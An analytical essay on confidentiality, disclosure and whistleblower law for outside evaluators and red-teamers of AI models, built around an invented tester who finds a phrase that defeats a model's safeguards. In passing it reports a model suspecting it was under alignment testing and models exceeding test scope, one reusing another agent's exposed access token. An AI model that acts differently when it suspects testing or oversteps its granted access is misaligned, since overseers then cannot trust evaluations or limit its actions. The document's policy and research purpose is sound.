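| Facts the public needs | The version tested, the time allowed, who paid and the main result | The developer, briefly, while it checks for errors or prepares a fix | Anyone deciding whether to use or regulate the model |

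A developer has a weaker claim over a dangerous finding than over its own designs. Evaluators keep such a finding secret to protect potential victims, so the developer can't cite the danger to stop an evaluator from telling someone else who could fix the same fault.

Evaluators may have to keep test material confidential even from the client. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the next version may score well from memory. For this reason, *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises keeping questions or answers private. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, adds that a developer could use published questions to generate similar training material, so holding back only a few would achieve little.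 A developer could fairly object that it cannot contest a bad score on questions it has never seen. An evaluator could address this by showing the developer some retired questions and letting an outside reviewer check the others.

A single finding often contains several kinds of information. When Ines, the freelance tester, finds a phrase that makes A's unreleased model drop its safeguards, her transcript shows how the model behaves, and A may treat that behavior as a trade secret. The phrase itself is dangerous. She may want to reuse the prompts that led her to it, and the public may need to know that the safeguards failed. She can leave the phrase out of what she publishes without keeping the failure secret.

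### Non-disclosure agreements and publication review

The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released, which it calls illustrative, differ in the publication rights they give evaluators. One lets an evaluator use its own work for noncommercial research if OpenAI approves the publication in writing. Its definition of confidential information includes anything the evaluator discovers by using a model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. The evaluator therefore has more freedom to publish once a model is released, but never gains that freedom if OpenAI only uses the model internally.

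Another excerpt is less restrictive. Under its terms, most information stops being confidential after two years, though trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers can also publish noncommercial work based on the public version of a model without asking permission. Two people who find the same flaw in the same public model could therefore have different rights to publish it, depending on which wording they signed.

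Review before publication is useful when it catches a factual mistake or removes instructions for an attack. But a reviewer whose approval is required can also refuse publication, or delay it until the model has been on sale for months and nobody is interested in the result. The contract terms are confidential too, so an evaluator might be unable to quote the clause that prevented publication.

A better agreement would limit the developer's review to errors and confidential details, and would treat silence after, say, ten working days as consent. It would also let the evaluator tell readers whether the developer had removed anything, as METR did in its October review of Anthropic's risk report. That disclosure is more informative than a general assurance of independence.

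OpenAI's excerpts allow disclosure when a law or court order requires it, although the evaluator must try to limit what it reveals. None contains an exception for a danger to other people. The law may sometimes protect a person who breaks an NDA to report such a danger, but evaluators should not have to break a contract to give an ordinary safety warning.

### Information barriers in a firm of 45

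A large law firm can sometimes act for two competitors by giving each its own lawyers, locking the files and forbidding the two teams to discuss their work. It has enough people to give each team a separate supervisor, and a compliance office can check who opened which file. Much of what the lawyers must protect is specific to one client, such as a planned takeover, and irrelevant to most of their other work.

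Irregular has about 45 staff, so it has far less room to separate them by client. Suppose 30 of them are technical and each of its four known developer clients needs a team of six. That leaves six people to run the shared test machines, review results and cover for illness. Those six and the chief executive would see work for all four clients. If a team lost its only specialist in a certain kind of attack, the firm would have to borrow someone from another team.

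Evaluators' knowledge is also harder to keep separate between clients. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with several AI clients could pass on tacit knowledge without meaning to. An engineer who has watched one client's monitoring system catch a particular trick may design a better test for another client without remembering where she got the idea. Restricting access to the first client's files would not prevent this.

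Completely separating the teams that serve different clients is also dangerous, because it can hide a fault that those clients share. Irregular could warn its other clients in July 2026 only because someone there could see that they used the same faulty environment. If four separate teams had each reported a fault only to their own client, nobody would have noticed that it was the same one. A small firm therefore needs a named person who can see safety faults across all its clients but takes no part in scoring their models.

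To control access to files and accounts, Charnock and colleagues recommend measures from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each role requires, logs of who opened what, and reading rooms on the developer's premises. Even a small firm can afford these. It could assign separate staff to each client only for projects that expose a model's internal design, and let the same engineers run simpler tests for several clients. This would be a weaker barrier than a law firm's, and the firm should tell clients so before they sign.

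### General skill and a client's material

A tester is worth hiring because of what she has learned on earlier jobs. If each client could claim all of that experience, she could never work for a second one. Ines may use her general knowledge that models often become less careful in long conversations, which she could have learned from published research or any client. She may not take A's list of failed attacks with her, or tell B that A's next model has a particular weakness. Before reusing a method, she can ask if she could explain it to a student without describing A's product or using anything she got from A. The phrase that defeats A's safeguards fails this test for now, because she discovered it through A's unreleased model.

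A similar question arose in recruitment when Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI after eight xAI employees left for OpenAI, two of whom allegedly took source code or other confidential material. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in February 2026. As Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains, California law does not treat possession of a trade secret as misappropriation, nor does it assume that someone in a similar new job will inevitably use what they know. xAI therefore had to show what OpenAI itself had done.

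xAI tried again and lost in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), the judge held that asking a recruit about past projects is not the same as encouraging theft. Otherwise, she wrote, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

This helps evaluation firms that hire from developers, but it protects Ines less. xAI had also sued one of the former employees personally, and even a weak claim could be expensive for a freelancer to fight. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describe trade secret suits as a powerful tool against competitors and former employees. An NDA can also cover information that is not a trade secret. Courts outside California may accept the argument that California rejects, which matters for evaluators based elsewhere,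 such as Irregular in Tel Aviv.

### The Scale suit and the uploaded files

The distinction is easier to apply when someone has copied documents. On 3 September 2025 Scale AI sued its rival Mercor and Eugene Ling, a former Scale executive. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that Ling had joined Mercor the month before, and that Scale accused him of giving Mercor more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) reports that Scale also accused him of downloading the documents to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor, and of meeting Mercor's chief executive while still working for Scale.

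Mercor denied wanting Scale's secrets. In a statement reported in TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor*, it said that Ling had told it about old documents on his personal drive, that it had never opened them, and that six days earlier it had offered to have him destroy them. As late as May 2026, Law360's case page, *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025), listed no coverage after the first report of the suit. The claims are still one side's allegations.

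Ling could lawfully take his experience of selling to AI developers to a competitor. But if he took the documents, he took Scale's material, whether or not anyone at Mercor read it. A supplier's customer files can also reveal a developer's plans. For example, a proposal to recruit fifty virologists for a developer suggests what that developer is about to test.

Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor, whose clients reportedly include OpenAI and Anthropic, was later hacked through an exploit linked to LiteLLM, an open-source project. A sample of the allegedly stolen data referred to Slack messages and included videos that appeared to show workers' conversations with Mercor's AI systems. While Meta investigated, it paused all its work with Mercor, and contractors filed five lawsuits over their own data. Barriers between project teams would not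 have helped much if a hacker could reach all the teams' records from outside.

AI companies' requests can also test contractors' duty of confidentiality to other employers. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* relays a January 2026 WIRED report that OpenAI and its supplier Handshake AI asked contractors for real work from past or current jobs, to help train and evaluate new models. They wanted actual spreadsheets, presentations and code, each paired with the original request from a manager or client. OpenAI provided a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to remove private and proprietary details. No lawsuit over the requests or change in the practice appears to have followed.

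A contractor might remove every name from a pricing model in good faith and still reveal her former employer's method. She would also have to judge what her contract with that employer made confidential, which OpenAI could not check because it had not read the contract, and she would be paid to provide the most realistic example she could. The judge in the xAI case approved of questions about past work, but her ruling does not establish that a company may ask for the files. OpenAI could avoid much of the risk by asking contractors to create new examples or show written permission for old ones. An evaluation firm should do the same when it asks a job applicant for a sample report.

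### When the flaw also affects a rival

Ines still has the phrase, which may also work on B's model. Staying silent would leave B's users exposed, but giving a warning could break her contract with A. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts, for instance, forbids an evaluator from using its own findings "other than to perform Services for OpenAI".

Coordinated disclosure, the usual practice among security researchers, offers a solution. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists duties for outsiders who report a flaw in an AI system to its developer. Ines could follow the steps below, which combine those duties with additional steps for warning a rival.

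1. She records the phrase, the model version and the result, and does nothing that could harm a user or disrupt a live system. If she comes across someone else's private data, she stops testing, reports it immediately and deletes her copies.
2. She promptly gives A the full details, including what she would need to keep out of a public report.
3. She and A consider who else may have the same weakness. She should not try the phrase on B's model without A's agreement, even if B also employs her, because that would be using A's confidential information for another client.
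4. A, Ines or a government institute warns B within days. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada regards developers and government institutes as suitable recipients for the details of such attacks, if the evaluator sends them securely.
5. B confirms that it has received the warning and decides what to do. Someone then checks whether the phrase still works on each model.
6. Ines publishes after an agreed period, which Longpre and colleagues put at usually 90 days. If no complete fix exists by then, she can describe the weakness and its seriousness without printing the phrase.

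The 90-day wait should apply only to publication. Waiting three months to tell B would leave B's users exposed while A worked on its own product. The two waiting periods belong in separate clauses because a developer may have good reasons for a long delay before publication but none for keeping a warning from a rival.

A could refuse permission at step 4, when Ines would have little bargaining power, so she should settle the matter before testing begins. The following is a draft clause, which a lawyer would need to adapt to the contract and the country.

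> **Warnings about shared weaknesses.** If the Evaluator reasonably believes that a weakness it finds also affects another organisation's AI system or test environment, and could cause serious harm, it may warn that organisation under this clause. The Evaluator must first show the Developer the proposed warning. The Developer then has five working days, or 24 hours if someone is already exploiting the weakness, to remove its Confidential Information. It may not block or delay the warning for any other reason. If the parties disagree, the independent expert named in this agreement decides within two days. The warning may describe the weakness, how to reproduce it, how serious it is and how to reduce the harm. For this purpose alone, these details are not the Developer's Confidential Information. The warning must not name the Developer or its models, or include its code, documents, training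 methods, model outputs or release plans. The Evaluator may send the warning only to an affected organisation or a government AI institute that has agreed to use it solely to find and fix the weakness, and not to publish it or try to identify the Developer. A warning that follows this clause does not breach any duty of confidentiality under this agreement. This clause remains in force after the agreement ends.

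Paragraph (c) is essential because without it a developer could strike out the whole warning as confidential. It works well for Ines, who found the phrase by typing prompts. If she had found it by reading the code of A's safety filter, she might not have been able to explain how to reproduce it without exposing the code. She could then have told B only what type of weakness to look for.

Leaving out A's name gives limited protection when an evaluator has so few clients. If B knows that its evaluator works for four developers, only three could be the source. But evaluators and developers already discuss such findings publicly without naming the developer involved. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that the UK's AISI had found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of a test. Two involved an OpenAI model, and OpenAI attributed the others to "another lab". It did not name that lab, even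 when it explained that its own model had reused an access token the lab's agent had left exposed online.

A developer might also object that it would be paying for research that helps its competitors. That is partly true, and the developer that buys the most testing would contribute the most warnings, but it would also receive warnings from testing that its competitors paid for. An evaluator could make the arrangement fairer by putting the same clause in every contract and refusing to remove it for a large client.

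### More access, more to protect

If Ines has only a chat window, she can reveal little about A's design. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, and a leak by an evaluator at the higher levels could do much more damage.

At AL1, evaluators get black-box access and minimal information about the model. They can question it and read its answers but not look inside. At AL2, they get substantial information and grey-box access to some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. At AL3, they get comprehensive information and white-box access, including the ability to retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for models with a sudden jump in abilities. They match the levels to the standards in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate"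 access without defining it. This is their interpretation of the Code, and it does not bind developers.

The word probabilities available at AL2 can be enough to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. Someone who can retrain the model and study its safety filters could learn how to bypass them. If that knowledge leaked, it would help criminals as well as competitors, and could harm the public that the test was meant to protect.

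Developers can reduce these risks by letting evaluators run deeper tests through a controlled interface, without handing over the model itself. Some stronger privacy tools are still awkward to use. For example, secure enclaves protect data while a computer processes it, but they require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think the risks are probably manageable, but they rely on the literature and expert discussions rather than a record of how often evaluators leak. Refusing deeper access is also risky, because evaluators with shallow access may miss a dangerous ability and the developer may then release the model. A leak is easier to blame on someone than a missed ability, so cautious security staff may give the risk of leaks too much weight.

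### What belongs in a published evaluation

The 2026 guidance from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada favours maximum transparency as a starting point. At a minimum, evaluators should publish the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. The limits include statistical uncertainty. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 74 to 89 per cent, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

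Evaluators should withhold attack methods, test sets they want to reuse, and questions about making weapons. They can instead explain how they built and checked the questions, and perhaps include harmless invented examples. The guidance separates three audiences. Developers may need every detail of an attack to fix it, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive sensitive material under controls, and the public should get enough to understand the result without learning how to repeat the attack. A public report on Ines's phrase could disclose that one short prompt defeated the safeguards in 18 of 20 dangerous conversations, and A would receive the prompt itself.

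This guidance is voluntary. The International Network's separate *Best Practice* for evaluators also does not cover red-teaming, so it gives red-teamers little help with how to report an attack.

OpenAI's guidance of 29 May 2026 asks evaluators to state which claim the test supports, the tools and safeguards in use, the number of attempts, the cost, and the checks for cheating, refusals and faulty questions. These details can change what a score means. When AISI raised the computing budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising, so anyone who saw only the lower score would have underestimated the model.

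Deeper access can also reveal something that the public needs to know. OpenAI cites an evaluation of GPT-5.5 in which Apollo Research made the model believe that a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, which was reassuring. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning. In 52 per cent of the samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, against zero in the comparison samples. If an NDA had kept the reasoning out of the report, readers would not have known of this reason to doubt the model's good behaviour.

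OpenAI makes its recommendations "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and its list of details for reports does not include conflicts of interest. An evaluator can easily address both problems by combining the two sets of guidance and writing "withheld at the developer's request" beside any item that a contract prevents it from disclosing.

### Testers without a contract

Many people test released models without signing an NDA, but they still have to accept the developer's terms of service. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that popular systems' terms prohibited much of the research that exposes weaknesses, such as getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account or take legal action for breaking these terms. Longpre and colleagues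 knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its images copied existing works.

Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several companies already offered rewards or legal protection for reports of ordinary security flaws, but generally not for reports that a model had produced hate speech or dangerous instructions. Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

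The proposed remedy is a safe harbour for researchers who follow agreed rules. The legal part is a promise by the company not to sue them. Under the technical part, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts and offers a transparent appeal if it does. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, so that the company would not choose who evaluates it.

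Criminals might call themselves researchers to gain protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person had done, including whether they had reported the flaw and kept it confidential for the agreed period. That reply is convincing for lawsuits, which come afterwards, but less convincing for account suspensions, because an automated system may have to react to a dangerous request before anyone can tell who sent it. A company also cannot promise immunity from criminal prosecution. The evidence that the rules deter research is limited too, because it comes mainly from informal discussions among people who did the research anyway and leaves out those whom the rules discouraged completely.

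OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the scope remained unclear. There is little evidence of wider adoption. Sinha and colleagues remarked in 2025 that such protection was often missing, but that general remark does not show which of the seven had changed their terms. A safe harbour at B would let Ines test B's public model without fearing a lawsuit from B, but it would not release her from her promise to A.

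## Who is protected when they report a danger?

Ines's promise to A would be hardest to defend if A were hiding a danger from the public. The law might then let her break the promise, but how well the law protects the person reporting depends as much on who pays them as on how serious the danger is.

Suppose a large Californian developer releases a model with a system card reporting that its safeguards block requests for help with biological weapons. Six weeks earlier the safeguards had failed in 9 of 50 test conversations, and the system card omits that test. Four people know this. A safety employee at the developer ran the test, and an employee of an outside evaluator repeated it. A freelancer working for an outsourcing firm held some of the conversations. A former contractor wrote the questions and signed an NDA that still binds him. Each believes that the omission misleads the public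 and wants to report it.

### From an exit agreement to new laws

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. He risked losing a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $2 million that he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and The Information reported that it has since removed the policy. Whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to investigate.

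In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were still legal. They asked developers to stop applying non-disparagement terms to criticism about risks, to set up anonymous reporting channels, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) presents the protections in California's SB 53 as a response to concerns from staff at these companies.

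SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, has been in force since January 2026. The European Union's older Whistleblower Directive applies to many industries and has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. To rely on the directive, the four would have to connect the missing test to a duty in the AI Act, such as the duty to evaluate the most capable models and document the results. The U.S. Congress's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect more people than SB 53 does, but it is still a bill.

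### The developer's safety employee

SB 53 protects the developer's safety employee best. It covers her as an "employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". To be protected, she needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk or that the developer has broken SB 53's rules on transparency.

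A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a specified way, such as by giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high, but it applies only to the first ground.

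She can use the second ground without predicting any deaths. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and it must not make a materially misleading statement about such risks. If the missing test was part of those assessments, leaving it out may break both rules. The developer could reply that a summary need not mention every test, or that its statement was reasonable and in good faith. She does not have to win that argument to keep her protection. If the failed test had been about food allergies, neither ground would easily apply.

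SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger to her manager, a covered colleague with authority to investigate, the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. It does not protect reports to journalists. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer must also give her an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on its investigation. It must share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except for any report that accuses them.

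If the developer dismisses her, she can sue. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other employees from reporting dangers. It can also award her lawyers' fees if she wins.

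A press officer at the same company who noticed the omission would have less protection, because assessing these risks is not part of a press officer's job. The press officer would have to rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. It protects employees who report lawbreaking, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

### The outside evaluator's employee

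It is unclear whether SB 53 protects the evaluator's employee from the developer. In AGORA's copy, the definition of a covered employee does not specify who the employer must be, and this employee's job is to assess dangerous models. SB 53 also forbids developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting. His lawyer could therefore argue that the NDA between the two firms cannot stop him from going to the Attorney General. The developer's lawyer could answer that other provisions, such as the duty to post notices in the developer's own workplaces, suggest that legislators meant to cover only the developer's staff. No court appears to have settled the question.

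An employee of an outside evaluator has firmer protection against his own employer. Under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the evaluator may not punish him for reporting a violation of the law to a manager or a government agency, even if the developer committed the violation. AB 1405, California's new law on AI auditors, also has a whistleblower clause.

But the developer has more reason to retaliate than the evaluator does, and it can retaliate by hiring a different firm. SB 53 gives the evaluator no claim if that happens, and neither would the federal bill, because both protect only individuals. Article 4 of the EU directive also protects companies for which a whistleblower works.

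The federal bill would protect him if he reported to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or a member of Congress. He could report either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that this standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. A breach of SB 53, a state law, would not count on its own, so he would have to argue that the developer had ignored the danger.

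The bill's protection for internal reports suits outside testing poorly, because it covers only reports to people at the firm that pays the worker. If he told the developer's head of safety about the missing test, and the evaluator dismissed him for upsetting its client, he would have no claim based on that conversation. Yet the head of safety could correct the system card fastest. Congress could fix this by also protecting reports to the client that commissioned the work.

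### The freelancer

California may treat the freelancer as an employee. Section 2775 of the Labor Code, which Littler's *AB 2257 in "Legislative Format"* (2020) reproduces, generally treats a paid worker as an employee unless the hiring firm proves otherwise. The firm must show that she is free from its control, that her work is outside its usual business, and that she runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. An outsourcing firm that supplies testers would struggle to prove that testing is outside its usual business. If it failed, she could use section 1102.5 against it. But she might have to argue about her status for months after losing the work, and the developer would still not be her employer.

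The federal bill avoids that argument by explicitly covering independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues credit a 2026 amendment with adding them, but the original text already includes them. She could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue if the Secretary had not reached a decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get the work back, with double back pay and compensation. She would have to file the complaint within 90 days, because the bill borrows its complaints procedure from aviation law. The longer limit of up to six years applies to the later lawsuit.

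However, the bill defines an employer as whoever pays the worker. If the developer asked the outsourcing firm to drop her, the firm could be liable for agreeing, but the developer might not be liable for asking.

European law covers the whole subcontracting chain. Article 4 of the EU whistleblower directive (European Union, 2024, consolidated text) protects self-employed people and "any persons working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers". A worker could report to a national authority or use the European Commission's online tool for AI Act breaches. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a notice from Latvia's central bank, describes the tool as open to people "professionally connected" to a provider, who may stay anonymous. The AI Office, which runs the tool, should normally give feedback within three months, or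 six in exceptional cases.

A freelancer may have the right to report a danger but not know whom to accuse. In the cooking-assistant example, the dietitian never learned the developer's name. She could name the outsourcing firm and let the authority ask it who the client was. She would also have seen only a few of the 50 conversations, so she could not tell whether the developer had since fixed the fault and repeated the test.

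### The former contractor

The former contractor has no job to lose, but he worries that the developer will sue him for breaking his NDA. SB 53 does not clearly protect someone who was never an employee. Like any member of the public, he can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. But leaving out a test is not in itself such an incident, and the office may choose not to review a report from the public.

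The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives him some help. It exempts people from liability under trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The Act does not clearly prevent a lawsuit for breach of contract. A court might refuse to enforce an NDA against a report of lawbreaking, but he would need a lawyer to find out.

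The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover former contractors and forbid contracts that waive the rights it creates. Its ban on retaliation mentions retaliation after employment ends, but for contractors it mentions only the terms of their work, so it may not stop a developer from suing a former contractor. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, wants Congress to ban agreements that discourage protected reports, as an SEC rule already does for reports of securities violations.

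In the EU he would be much safer. The directive covers people whose working relationship has ended, and Article 21 frees them from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed they had to do so to reveal the breach. But workers' protection depends on the national laws that implement the directive. A 2024 Commission report, cited by the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, found weaknesses in several countries' laws, including in their protection against retaliation. AIWI advises all insiders to consult a lawyer before reporting to the AI Office, and says those in the United States may qualify for the SEC's protection only through a separate procedure.

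### The four people compared

The table assumes that all four honestly and reasonably believe what they report. The EU column applies to someone who can rely on a member state's national law, which a tester in California often cannot.

| Person | Whom they may tell in California | What California or current federal law protects | Remedy available now | EU law | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
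| Developer's safety employee | Manager, colleague who can investigate, anonymous channel, Attorney General, federal authority | Reports of catastrophic danger or of a breach of SB 53 | Lawsuit, temporary court order, lawyers' fees | Protected as a worker | Protected; double back pay and her job back |
| Evaluator's employee | His own manager or a government agency | Reports of lawbreaking; SB 53 may also apply | Lawsuit against the evaluator; a claim against the developer is uncertain | Protected, and so is the evaluator as a firm | Protected against the evaluator, but not for telling the developer |
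| Freelancer | The outsourcing firm or a government agency, if she counts as an employee | Reports of lawbreaking, on the same condition | Lawsuit against the outsourcing firm, on the same condition | Protected whether self-employed or working under a subcontractor | Protected against the outsourcing firm only |
| Former contractor | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence | Trade secrets revealed to report suspected lawbreaking | A defence if the developer sues over trade secrets | Protected, including against claims under the NDA | Protected in principle, but a lawsuit over the NDA may still be possible |

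The protections in the last column may never become law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. He and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. The original bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

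Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the protections in the California column. It would replace state safety laws for frontier models with federal ones, according to Representative Lori Trahan's office, as cited in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If the bill removed SB 53's transparency rules, the safety employee would lose the easier of her two grounds for reporting.

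### When a contract is not renewed

Even a dismissal can be hard to challenge. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. But a dismissal at least has a date, a stated reason and a decision-maker, and her lawyer can compare the stated reason with her earlier performance reviews.

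A freelancer may find it hard to prove retaliation because her contract can run out without anyone deciding to end it or giving a reason. The outsourcing firm can point to a smaller budget or a finished project. If the developer complained about her by phone, she may never hear of it, and she cannot easily see whether other testers got more work. If she reported anonymously, her case is even harder, because she has to show that the firm knew she made the report.

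Suppose a developer normally dismisses 2 in 100 testers a year, but dismisses 32 in 100 of those who report a danger. Reporting then accounts for 30 of the 32 dismissals, or 94 per cent. Now suppose an outsourcing firm normally lets 40 in 100 freelance testers' contracts lapse, but lets 70 in 100 lapse among those who report. Retaliation again accounts for 30 people losing their work, but that is only 43 per cent of the 70 lapsed contracts. On these figures, a court that asks whether retaliation was more likely than not the cause would find for the dismissed tester and against the freelancer.

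SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the developer only after the employee has shown that her report probably played a part in how she was treated. The freelancer cannot show this. Under Article 21 of the EU directive, a whistleblower need only show that she made a report and then suffered some harm, and the court presumes retaliation unless the firm can justify its decision. But the directive's examples of retaliation include failing to renew a temporary employment contract and ending a services contract early, not failing to renew a services contract. The list is not exhaustive, so a freelancer could still argue that non-renewal was retaliation.

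She would also struggle to calculate her loss. Double back pay, which is worth a lot to a salaried employee, is worth very little to someone who was never promised more work. It would help if outsourcing firms recorded why they stopped offering work to a tester and kept every client request to remove one.

### Developers' own policies

A tester who distrusts the courts may prefer the developer's own reporting channel. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes known responses from four developers as of November 2025. OpenAI reported a public policy, Anthropic and xAI reported policies that they kept private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. According to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic had publicly listed three main channels for employees to report safety concerns in confidence, and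 planned to publish more.

AIWI's *AI Companies* compares the whistleblowing policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. All six disclosed something about their policies, but only OpenAI made its policy and system public. None met AIWI's standard for openness about the outcomes of reports. Without that information, a worker cannot tell whether earlier reports led to any changes.

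A published policy can still be inadequate. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's policy for giving little detail about how it would protect employees. Reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the employee sued. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can usually dismiss them without giving a reason, and they could lose large future payouts. OpenAI has since issued a new policy, which The Information compared with Anthropic's.

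Contractors may not be able to use these channels. The descriptions of Anthropic's channels and Transformer's criticism of OpenAI's policy both concern employees. SB 53 requires an anonymous channel only for covered employees, so a developer can exclude every freelancer and still comply. A contractor who finds a hotline number should check whether the policy also protects contractors from retaliation. Otherwise, the developer may be able to respond to her report by asking the outsourcing firm to drop her.

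### How wide should protection be?

Sayidali and colleagues argue for wide protection because insiders see the risks of AI first, and many of those risks involve nothing illegal. They are campaigners as well as analysts, since Koch founded AIWI, but their argument is sound. It also applies to contractors. In the invented case, the freelancer held conversations that the developer's directors may never have read. A law that protected only employees would also give a developer a reason to outsource the tests most likely to embarrass it.

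The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects whistleblowers at listed companies, offers a precedent. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that this protection also covers employees of a listed company's private contractors, such as its outside accountants. Employees of an outside AI evaluator are in much the same position as those accountants. But listed companies file reports with a regulator that can check them, and AI developers have no federal equivalent.

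OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against whistleblower provisions, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. SB 53 partly addresses this concern by exempting employees' reports from the state's public records law and requiring officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing reports on. The federal bill does not require recipients to consider either, and it protects reports to any member of Congress. This is a weakness when a report could contain instructions for defeating a safeguard against biological weapons. The four people could avoid the problem by reporting that 9 of 50 conversations failed and offering the transcripts only to an official equipped to store them securely.

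Some evidence also suggests that most whistleblowers first raise their concerns internally. *Call on AI Companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites data from the SEC's whistleblower programme in which three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the problem within their organisations. Award recipients may not be typical whistleblowers, and few freelancers have an internal channel to try first. The figure supports giving contractors such a channel more than it supports the claim that they would not leak.

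Extending protection to freelancers will probably produce more mistaken reports, because someone who sees only part of a test is more likely to misunderstand it. SB 53 and the federal bill both require a reasonable belief, so they protect people who make honest mistakes but not people who invent claims. The EU directive also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report falsehoods. A confidential channel limits the harm from honest mistakes, because the developer can show an investigator the repeated test before anyone accuses it in public. No figures exist yet on how many reports about AI safety turn out to be wrong, but California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year from January 2027, which may provide the first.

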